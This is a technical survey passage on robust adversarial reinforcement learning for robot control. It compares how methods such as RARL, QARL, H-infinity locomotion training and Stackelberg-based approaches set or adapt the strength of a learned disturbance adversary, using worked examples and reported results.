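Plain RARL beat ordinary training on every robot here, so its adversary was not too strong at these settings. DICARL did best on three robots and came close to the best on the fourth. On the double pendulum, training with random masses did worse than ordinary training, even though it used the same masses as the test. Zhai and colleagues suspect that some combinations of masses are so top-heavy that they make learning harder. If so, training can become too difficult even when no adversary is choosing the worst case.

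They then raised the adversary's force cap from 1.3 to 5.8 and trained RARL and DICARL again at each level. The results varied by robot:

- On the single and double pendulums, RARL's performance collapsed once the cap was high enough, and it no longer learned a stable policy. DICARL tolerated stronger adversaries.
- On HalfCheetah, the cap made no significant difference. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the robot's larger stability margin.
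- On the Hopper, the results of both methods rose and fell erratically. A forward push is more likely to bring down a robot that hops forward than a backward push is, so a higher cap does not necessarily produce a more effective adversary.

The pendulum results look like a threshold, but they don't show whether raising the cap made the task impossible or let the adversary win before the protagonist had learned anything. DICARL's success at the same caps doesn't settle this, because its adversary has a different objective and may not use the force in the most damaging way. One would have to test DICARL's trained protagonists against a new, unrestrained adversary with the same cap. If any of them kept the pole up, RARL's failure at that cap would be a failure of training, but if none did, the question would remain open.

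Zhai and colleagues also trained a quadcopter controller in simulation, adding 10 percent random noise to its motor signals, and then flew it through racing gates without further training. The quadcopter carried payloads of up to 99 grams. Its average tracking errors in pitch and roll were 39 and 63 percent lower than with a conventional controller, but its yaw error was 40 percent higher. The flight tests did not include a RARL controller, so they don't show whether the constraint was responsible for these results.

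### Cases where a good policy was available

In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) provide clearer evidence that RARL can fail on a solvable task. They limited the disturbance to a known multiple of the state and input, so that standard robust control could produce a linear controller with a proof of stability. They trained RARL on the same systems and tested every controller against a disturbance optimized to harm it.

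On two randomly generated linear systems with five states, RARL did well under ordinary conditions but became unstable under the worst-case disturbance. The robust linear controller stayed stable on both systems, so at least one policy could withstand the disturbance. RARL also frequently became unstable during training.

It withstood the disturbance on the other three systems. Its worst-case cost was 41.2 on a cart-pole, compared with 42.2 for the robust linear controller, and 63.1 on a planar quadrotor, compared with 64.8. On a small electricity grid, it stayed stable at about twice the linear controller's cost. The experiment doesn't show whether the two failures came from a fragile starting policy or a bad learning rule, but a policy that could withstand the disturbance existed for all five systems.

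Recent work suggests that RARL often avoids outright collapse at the settings researchers use. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, which proposes a method called RACER, tested RARL on four simulated tasks in September 2026. A new adversary learned to attack each protagonist after it was trained. The ordinary agent faced no adversary in this comparison.

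| Task | Ordinary training, no attack | RARL under attack | RACER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 261 | 258 | 300 |
| Hopper-Stand | 119 | 153 | 190 |
| Cheetah-Run | 275 | 268 | 310 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498 | 498 | 499 |

RARL's returns under attack were about as high as the ordinary agent's returns without an attack. The differences between RARL and RACER are also uncertain, because each method had only five training runs and the standard deviations on the Hopper were more than 100. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a learned adversary regularly ruins training, though a stronger adversary might still have done so.

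The single-pendulum results of Lee and Lee are consistent with this. On their double pendulum, a fall ended the episode with a penalty. Under a constant test force of 4, the pendulum fell in 54 to 100 percent of episodes with RARL and the other methods they compared. Those methods included ordinary training, so the falls alone don't show that the adversary had damaged learning.

Agents trained with Lee and Lee's own method fell in only 8 percent of cases. The method rewards the adversary for the ratio of total cost to total squared disturbance, so a larger push raises the reward only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared push. At zero force, the method's cost was about one thirtieth that of ordinary training on the double pendulum, but about three times that of ordinary training on the single pendulum. Lee and Lee conclude that restraining the adversary helps most when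 a fall is hard to recover from.

As in the force-cap results of Zhai and colleagues, HalfCheetah was hard to disrupt in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), even though the adversary corrupted the robot's observations instead of pushing it. The study exposed HalfCheetah to the adversary at every step of data collection because its training was less prone to collapse.

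An adversary can also slow learning without stopping it. RACER builds on soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that keeps two estimates of each action's value and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating it. Under attack, the two estimates differ more and the lower one becomes too low, so RACER penalizes the difference between them. The effect of this penalty depended on its weight. On Walker-Run, the average return over a range of changed masses and frictions rose from 214 without the penalty to 264 at a weight of 0.0001, but fell to 205 at 0.001.

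RACER also changes when the adversary attacks. During ordinary adversarial training, many of the walker's recorded states have a low torso, a body far from upright and a forward speed close to zero. The protagonist learns little about walking from further pushes in these states. RACER adds up such warning signs into a risk score and subtracts it from the adversary's reward, so the adversary has less to gain from attacking a walker that is already falling. On Walker-Run, this produced higher and more consistent returns than ignoring risk, while strengthening the attacks in risky states made training unstable and lowered the final return.

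## Adjusting the adversary's strength during training

A force that knocks over an untrained protagonist within a few steps may be good practice for the same protagonist a thousand episodes later, so a fixed limit on the adversary's force has to suit both stages. Song and Schneider (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, point out that an expert often has to tune adversarial agents so that they don't become too hard for the protagonist. Several methods replace part of that tuning with a rule. The rule may raise the adversary's limit on a schedule, tie the limit to the protagonist's return, adjust the penalty for applying force according to the damage that force does, or reward the adversary for keeping the task solvable.

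### Force on a timetable

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that goes from easy to hard. Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, raise the adversary's strength along a straight line. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, tested this schedule over 200 training iterations. The force cap $W$ was zero until iteration 40, reached its full value at iteration 160 and stayed there. In between, at iteration $i$, it was

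$$W(i) = W_{\max}\,\frac{i - 40}{120}$$

They chose the two turning points partly from earlier experiments with hand-made curricula.

The weakness of a timetable is that it raises the adversary's cap whether or not the protagonist keeps up. In the top-heavy pole example from the previous section, no policy can hold the pole up once the cap exceeds 0.83. If the full cap is 1, the schedule passes 0.83 at iteration 140, and the protagonist trains on an impossible task for the last 60 iterations. A full cap of 0.8 keeps the task solvable, but the cap passes 0.75 at about iteration 152, and a protagonist that has learned to use only 90 percent of its force then starts to let the pole fall.

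### An adversary that makes mistakes

Reddi and colleagues' own method, QARL, leaves the force cap alone and changes how well the adversary chooses its pushes. A temperature $\alpha$ controls this. In state $s$, the adversary picks the push $w$ with a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{J(s,w)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $J(s,w)$ is the protagonist's expected return after that push. Suppose the adversary has only two pushes to choose from, and one of them lowers the return by 10 more than the other. At a temperature of 100 it picks the more harmful push 52 percent of the time, at 10 it does so 73 percent of the time, and at 1 almost always.

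Game theorists call an agent that sometimes picks worse actions boundedly rational. When both agents respond to each other in this way, their strategies form a quantal response equilibrium, which gives QARL its name. It approaches a saddle point as both temperatures go to zero. The corresponding game is

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\mu,\nu) + \beta\,H(\mu) - \alpha\,H(\nu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two policies, $H$ is a policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and $\beta$ is the protagonist's temperature. Each agent earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. Soft actor-critic learns policies of approximately this form, so Reddi and colleagues use it for both agents.

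Suppose a current can push a boat by at most $W$ per step. Lowering the temperature gradually turns the current from random noise into a worst-case opponent. At a very high temperature, the current picks its push uniformly between $-W$ and $W$. The mean squared push is then $W^2/3$, LQR is the best controller, and the average cost is about $0.54\,W^2$ per step. At zero temperature, the current always pushes outward at full force, and the average cost is at least $2W^2$ per step.

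In the linear game with a penalty on effort and no cap, temperature would have no such effect. Let $y$ be the error that the controller leaves behind and $m$ the weight on the next position, as in the one-step game. The density of the adversary's push is then proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{m\,(y+w)^2 - \gamma^2 w^2}{\alpha}\right)$$

If $\gamma^2 > m$, this is a bell curve centered on the same worst-case push as before, $\frac{m}{\gamma^2-m}\,y$, with variance $\frac{\alpha}{2(\gamma^2-m)}$. A higher temperature only spreads the pushes around that center, which raises the cost by a constant that doesn't depend on the controller. The best controller and the level of $\gamma$ at which the game breaks down are therefore the same at every temperature. So QARL's temperature weakens the adversary only because its force is capped or the task is nonlinear.

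The temperature has the same units as the return, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. QARL's average temperature starts at 0.05 and moves toward 0.001. At a temperature of 0.05, an adversary choosing between two pushes whose returns differ by 0.5 picks the more harmful one more than 99.9 percent of the time. Reddi and colleagues describe the initial adversary as completely irrational, but it is close to random only while the protagonist earns so little that no push changes the return much.

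### Letting the return set the pace

Lowering the temperature on a timetable would bring back the problem of the linear schedule, so QARL ties it to the protagonist's progress. The trainer draws temperatures from a probability distribution $p_\omega$, where $\omega$ stands for the parameters that determine its shape. After each round of training, the following problem determines the next distribution:

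$$\min_{\omega}\ D\big(p_\omega \,\|\, p_{\text{target}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim p_\omega}\big[J(\alpha)\big] \ge \xi, \qquad D\big(p_\omega \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}\big) \le \epsilon$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The target distribution sits just above zero temperature, where the adversary is fully rational. The objective lowers the temperature toward this target. The condition on the return $J$ stops the temperature from falling if the protagonist's expected return would drop below a threshold $\xi$, and the condition with $\epsilon$ limits how much the temperature can change in one round. In a run on the Hopper, the temperature fell while the return was above the threshold and stayed level or rose again while the return was below it.

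If the step limit $\epsilon$ is too small, training ends before the adversary has become rational, and if it is too large, the adversary's behavior changes too abruptly for the protagonist to adapt. Reddi and colleagues found that a single intermediate value, 0.5, worked on all their tasks.

QARL uses a return threshold chosen separately for each task, and most of these thresholds are very low. On the Hopper it is 5, in episodes of 500 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step. A return below 5 means that the robot has more or less stopped hopping, so the rule only protects against total failure. QARL automates the pace of the curriculum but still needs a maximum force chosen for each task, from 0.0005 on a two-link pendulum called Acrobot to 10 on a running four-legged robot, because larger forces on sensitive systems made the protagonist's policy collapse.

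A variant called Force Curriculum uses the same rule to control force directly. The trainer draws force caps instead of temperatures and raises them only while the return stays above $\xi$.

### Results on fifteen tasks

Reddi and colleagues compared these methods on 15 simulated tasks, with 10 training runs per method. One of the methods adds random noise to RARL's learning updates to help the agents escape from poor solutions. To measure performance, they froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. To measure robustness, they removed the adversary and varied properties such as mass and friction. The table gives the average change relative to plain soft actor-critic, trained without an adversary.

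| Method | What changes during training | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | nothing | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with noisy updates | amount of noise in learning | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force Curriculum | force cap, tied to return | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Linear schedule | force cap, on a timetable | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| QARL | temperature, tied to return | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Only QARL improved on plain training in both respects. Reddi and colleagues attribute the other methods' lower performance to strong adversarial forces that hindered learning.

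RARL and Force Curriculum used the same places to push and the same maximum forces, so comparing them isolates the effect of raising the force gradually. Raising the cap gradually made the average result worse on both measures, so starting with a weak adversary doesn't by itself explain QARL's advantage. Force Curriculum may have done worse because a capped adversary that has just begun to learn is too weak for the protagonist to learn anything from it, while an adversary that chooses badly but can use its full force exposes the protagonist to strong pushes from the start. The experiments don't test this explanation.

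The linear schedule's result is harder to interpret because its adversary differed from RARL's. It acted through the protagonist's own motors instead of pushing on the body, and it searched for each action by gradient descent instead of learning a policy. A linear force schedule with RARL's adversary might have done better or worse.

In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary controlled a sideways wind in one zone. RARL's robot settled on a poor policy, while QARL's learned to brace one leg against the ground and move with the others. Reddi and colleagues then increased the wind to as much as four times the training force. QARL's robot withstood the strongest wind, Force Curriculum's sometimes reached the goal, and the other methods failed.

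Force Curriculum thus did better than RARL here, although it did worse on average over 15 tasks. The threshold may be part of the reason. In the maze, the reward is at most 5 per step, so the robot can earn at most 2,500 in a 500-step episode, and Reddi and colleagues set the threshold at 2,000. The wind could therefore grow only once the robot was doing well, whereas on the Hopper the force could grow as long as the robot was not failing completely.

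### A moving bound on the cost of a push

Other methods keep the penalty on effort but adjust its size during training. In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) used such a method to train four-legged robots to withstand shoves. Researchers usually train such robots in simulation with random forces of up to 30 newtons. When Long and colleagues set the limit at 100 newtons from the start, training collapsed. Raising it gradually to that level prevented the collapse, but the final policy was worse than one trained against a learned adversary. Long and colleagues suggest that late in training, random forces are too easy to withstand because of both their size and their direction.

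Their adversary, the disturber, is a neural network that sees the robot's state and chooses a three-dimensional force on its trunk, clipped at 100 newtons. The cost $C$ of a step is the gap between the largest possible task reward and the actual one, where the task reward covers matters such as following the commanded speed and staying level. The disturber tries to maximize the sum of

$$C - \eta\,|w|$$

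where $\eta$ is the price per newton. The robot's policy maximizes its usual reward subject to the condition

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,|w| - C + V(s) - V(s')\big] > 0$$

$V$ is the predicted future cost, and $s'$ is the next state. Over a run, the $V$ terms cancel except for the first and last, like the $M$ terms in the linear game. If the condition holds in every state the robot visits, its average cost is at most $\eta$ times the average force. This bound holds only for the disturber the robot faces, while the gain of a linear system applies to every possible disturbance. The bound is also linear in force, so $\eta$ is not directly comparable to $\gamma$ or $\gamma^2$.

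Long and colleagues enforce the condition by adding it to the policy's objective with a multiplier that grows whenever the policy violates it. The policy doesn't control the force or its weight in the condition, so the added term mainly makes the task reward count more relative to auxiliary goals such as smooth movement.

They don't fix a value for $\eta$. After each iteration, they replace it with

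$$\eta_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,\eta + 0.1\,\frac{\sum C}{\sum |w|}$$

so the bound follows the ratio of cost to force in recent training. Whatever value it starts from, only about a tenth of that value's influence remains after 22 iterations, and training lasts 5,000. Zhai and colleagues use a constant for the same purpose in their constraint. A moving bound spares the designer from guessing an achievable value, but it doesn't hold the robot to a fixed standard. If the policy gets worse, the measured ratio rises and the bound loosens.

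Long and colleagues compared four policies on slopes, stairs and uneven ground. The first used the full method. The second kept the disturber but left out the added condition. The third kept the condition but replaced the disturber with random forces that grew to 100 newtons, and the fourth used those random forces without the condition.

- Under continuous random forces of up to 100 newtons, the full method followed a commanded speed of 1 meter per second at least as well as training on random forces alone, which had prepared for exactly this test. The policy with a disturber but without the condition failed immediately on every terrain.
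- Under shoves of 150 newtons that lasted half a second, the full method followed the command more precisely and recovered better, especially on stairs and uneven ground.
- They then trained a new disturber against each frozen policy for 500 rounds. The other policies failed at the first attack, while the full method withstood many attacks.

They also trained a robot to walk on its hind legs against forces of up to 50 newtons. When shoved with 100 to 150 newtons in tests, it fell far less often than a robot trained against random forces. They then ran the policies on real robots, which climbed stairs, crossed slippery ground and withstood kicks and pulls. These trials show that the policies work outside the simulator but include no comparison with other training methods.

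### Maximizing the ratio itself

In March 2026, Lee and Lee proposed doing without a price altogether. They argue that constraints like those of Long and Zhai add computation and need delicate tuning. Their adversary maximizes, and their protagonist minimizes, the ratio

$$\frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\text{expected discounted cost}}{\text{expected discounted energy of the disturbance}}$$

They take the logarithm, which turns the ratio into a difference, $\ln J_1 - \ln J_2$. The adversary then changes its policy parameters $\phi$ in the direction

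$$\frac{\nabla_\phi J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla_\phi J_2}{J_2} \;=\; \frac{1}{J_1}\left(\nabla_\phi J_1 - \frac{J_1}{J_2}\,\nabla_\phi J_2\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the adversary's gradient in the soft-constrained game, with the current ratio in place of $\gamma^2$. A fractional objective is therefore a penalized game in which the penalty coefficient always equals the two agents' current ratio. If the adversary finds a more efficient attack, the ratio rises, and so does the penalty on further effort.

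In a linear system that starts from rest, and without discounting, the largest ratio against a fixed controller is the square of its gain, so a protagonist that minimizes this ratio is looking for $\gamma^*$. For the boat, the minimizing controller would apply the full correction. But with a noisy sensor, the continuous-time boat's controller at $\gamma^*$ has an infinite average cost under ordinary noise. A designer who fixes $\gamma$ can keep it safely above $\gamma^*$, but the fractional objective removes that choice.

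Besides the pendulum tests described in earlier sections, Lee and Lee tested this method on two robot arms, with ten training runs per method. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target, and in Pusher, a larger arm has to slide an object into place. These experiments also capped the adversary's force, limiting it to between −1 and 1 in Reacher and between −0.5 and 0.5 in Pusher.

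Lee and Lee tested the trained arms with random forces that stayed constant during each episode. In Reacher, both the new method and RARL had low average costs that varied little between runs. In Pusher, RARL's costs were higher and much more variable, while the new method had the lowest average and the smallest spread. The new method also did well across a range of joint damping and gear settings. They attribute RARL's weaker results on Pusher to an overly aggressive adversary.

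### When the robot has a cost without any disturbance

If the cost is positive even without a disturbance, the ratio of cost to disturbance grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks to zero. H-infinity control avoids this problem by starting the system from rest, but a robot arm that starts away from its target has some cost even without a disturbance.

Suppose the boat starts at distance 1 under the LQR controller, and the adversary pushes it outward once, at the first step:

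| Size of the push | Total cost | Cost divided by energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 176 |
| 0.01 | 1.63 | 16,306 |

From rest, no disturbance achieves a ratio above 3.62 against this controller, but from distance 1 the adversary can make the ratio arbitrarily large by pushing less. Its best strategy is to do almost nothing, so the protagonist learns the ordinary LQR controller. Subtracting the undisturbed cost of 1.62 doesn't solve the problem. A small push adds a cost roughly proportional to its size, but its energy is proportional to the square of that size, so the ratio still grows as the push shrinks.

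Lee and Lee's method assumes that both parts of the ratio are positive. For costs that are not, they suggest adding a large enough constant, which they say preserves the structure of the saddle point. That holds when the objective is a difference, but not when it is a ratio. Adding 1 to the total cost also adds $1/J_2$ to the ratio, which rewards the adversary for small disturbances. The constant would create the problem even for a boat that starts from rest.

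A constant in the denominator would help. If the adversary maximizes $J_1/(J_2 + b)$, the boat's best controller is the one from the penalized game at the level where

$$M(\gamma)\,x_0^2 = \gamma^2\, b$$

For a starting distance of 1, $b = 1$ gives the optimal level, $\gamma = 1.41$, and $b = 0.44$ gives $\gamma = 2$. Lowering $b$ to 0.001 gives $\gamma$ of about 40, which is hardly different from having no adversary. The constant now determines the adversary's strength, so the designer again has to choose a number. Lee and Lee add a small constant to their denominators only to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

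Several things could have kept the adversary active in Lee and Lee's experiments. They add random exploration noise to its pushes, so the protagonist always meets some disturbance, and the networks only approximate the best response. If the learned pushes did shrink, the method would resemble training on random noise, which already did well against RARL on the double pendulum. Lee and Lee report costs but not the size of the learned disturbances, so it is unclear whether the pushes shrank. The penalty on the adversary's energy is also uncertain, because one printed formula divides both of the adversary's terms by the average cost, which would fix the penalty at 1 per unit of energy. This is probably a misprint, since the loss function divides each term by its own average.

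Long and colleagues' disturber maximizes the robot's cost minus a penalty on force, so a tiny push doesn't give it an unlimited payoff. Small forces can still cause a problem because the penalty per newton moves toward the measured ratio of cost to force. Suppose a robot has a cost of 0.2 per step without a disturbance, and each newton adds 0.005. At a penalty of 0.003 per newton, the disturber does best to push with the full 100 newtons. The measured ratio is then $0.7/100 = 0.007$, so the penalty moves toward 0.007. After seven updates it passes 0.005, and pushing now reduces the disturber's payoff. If the forces then shrink, the measured ratio and the penalty rise further.

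The same pattern holds for other numbers. A disturber that does nothing earns the undisturbed cost. An optimal disturber therefore pushes only if $C - \eta|w|$ is at least that large, which means the measured ratio must be greater than $\eta$. Against a fixed policy, a disturber that always responds optimally would raise $\eta$ until it stopped pushing. A real disturber learns gradually and acts partly at random, so it may keep pushing for much longer. Long and colleagues' disturber produced a better policy than random forces did, which suggests that it remained active for at least a useful part of training.

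### Rewarding the adversary for solvable tasks

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, adjust what the adversary wants instead of what it may do. They train a third agent, the oracle, on the same task under the adversary's current strategy. The adversary maximizes

$$-\alpha\,(\text{protagonist's return}) + (1-\alpha)\,(\text{oracle's return})$$

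where $\alpha$ is now a weight between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the adversary is purely hostile. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it maximizes the protagonist's regret, as in the PAIRED method of Dennis and colleagues. At $\alpha = 0$ it only tries to make the task easy for the oracle.

On the top-heavy pole, the weight $\alpha$ hardly matters. Against a protagonist that uses 90 percent of its force, an adversary that chooses its own force cap picks one between 0.75 and 0.83 for any $\alpha$ above zero and up to about 0.98. Only an almost purely hostile adversary chooses a cap that makes the task impossible. The weight has little effect because the gap between the oracle's 1,000 steps and the protagonist's 16 or fewer is so large. It matters more when the gap between success and failure is smaller.

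Huang and colleagues also offer a way to set $\alpha$ automatically. At each update, they compute one direction that would hurt the protagonist and another that would help the oracle. They then choose the weight $\alpha$ so that the combined direction makes the most progress on whichever goal improves less, and they smooth the weight over time.

Their protagonist also takes the adversary's reaction into account. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. This matches how engineers use a robot, because they fix its policy before disturbances occur. Each update to the protagonist's policy includes an estimate of how the adversary's best response would change. This estimate requires second derivatives of the adversary's objective, which take a lot of computation for large networks.

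In a simulated highway merge, the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. After about 20 iterations, a purely hostile adversary had learned to block the lane, and the protagonist's reward stayed at its minimum for the rest of training. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the protagonist learned to merge and then move immediately to the far lane, and it handled other levels of aggressiveness much better.

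The weight $\alpha$ mattered more in a lunar-landing game in which the adversary delayed the protagonist's actions by up to 10 steps. Policies trained with $\alpha$ at 0.4 or 0.5 were robust to different delays, while those trained at 0 were fragile and those trained at 0.6 or 1 were too cautious. Setting the weight automatically worked about as well as the best fixed values. With $\alpha$ held at 0.5, the Stackelberg update also made training more stable than ordinary alternating updates did, so the adversary's goal and the learning rule each contributed. All methods did poorly at delays of more than 4 steps.

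This approach depends on the oracle's ability, just as PAIRED depends on its antagonist's. The attacks of Schott and colleagues (2026) also depend on good estimates of what is achievable, but they can vary the limit from state to state.

### A curriculum compared with bisection

A curriculum with a return threshold resembles the search for $\gamma^*$. In both, the adversary's strength is set, a test is run, and the result determines the next strength. The curriculum compares the agent's return with the threshold, where the search uses the Riccati test.

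The closest match is Wu and Vorobeychik's *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022). Their adversary alters the images a game-playing agent sees, and they raise the limit on each pixel's change in steps of 1/255 of the brightness range. At each level, they train from the best agent so far, up to a set number of times, and keep the best result. In one version, they then test that agent at higher levels and skip to the first level it can't yet handle.

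Repeating the training made a large difference in the game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. An agent that moved up one level at a time, with a single attempt at each, scored −21 under attacks of 20/255. Agents trained with Wu and Vorobeychik's method scored about 21 at both that level and 25/255. A gradual increase can thus fail badly when each stage builds on a poor result from the one before. Skipping ahead saved time but had mixed effects on the scores. In the game BankHeist, it raised the score under attacks of 15/255 from 251 to 587 but lowered it at 10/255 from 989 to 664.

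The test used in bisection is correct up to rounding errors and covers every controller, whereas the test in a curriculum covers only the current policy. Failing the curriculum's test therefore does not show whether the next level is possible. On the top-heavy pole, for example, a protagonist that never learns to use more than 90 percent of its force would stop the curriculum at a cap of 0.75, although another policy could handle 0.83. In this respect, a curriculum is more like measuring the gain of one controller than finding $\gamma^*$.

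The test is also noisy. QARL uses 30 episodes to update its temperature. Even if the protagonist succeeded in all 30, its true failure rate could be almost 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This is one reason to let a curriculum step back, as QARL does when the return drops. Unlike bisection, a curriculum can then recover from a wrong test result, but its search has no definite end.

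More episodes would reduce the noise, but a pass still wouldn't be a guarantee, because the result also depends on how well the adversary has learned. For example, an agent that Wu and Vorobeychik trained for comparison in the game Freeway scored 9.7 under attacks of up to 10/255 and 18.0 under attacks of up to 20/255. An attacker with the larger limit can use any attack that the smaller one allows, so the true worst-case score can't rise with the limit. The attacks at 20/255 must have missed some of the agent's weaknesses, even though they ran four kinds of attack and reported the lowest score.

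Reddi and Long both ran a stricter check after training by freezing the protagonist and training a new adversary against it. This can reveal weaknesses that the original adversary missed, but it only shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the attack the new adversary finds. For a fixed linear controller, the eigenvalue test covers every disturbance, so it doesn't require finding the worst one.
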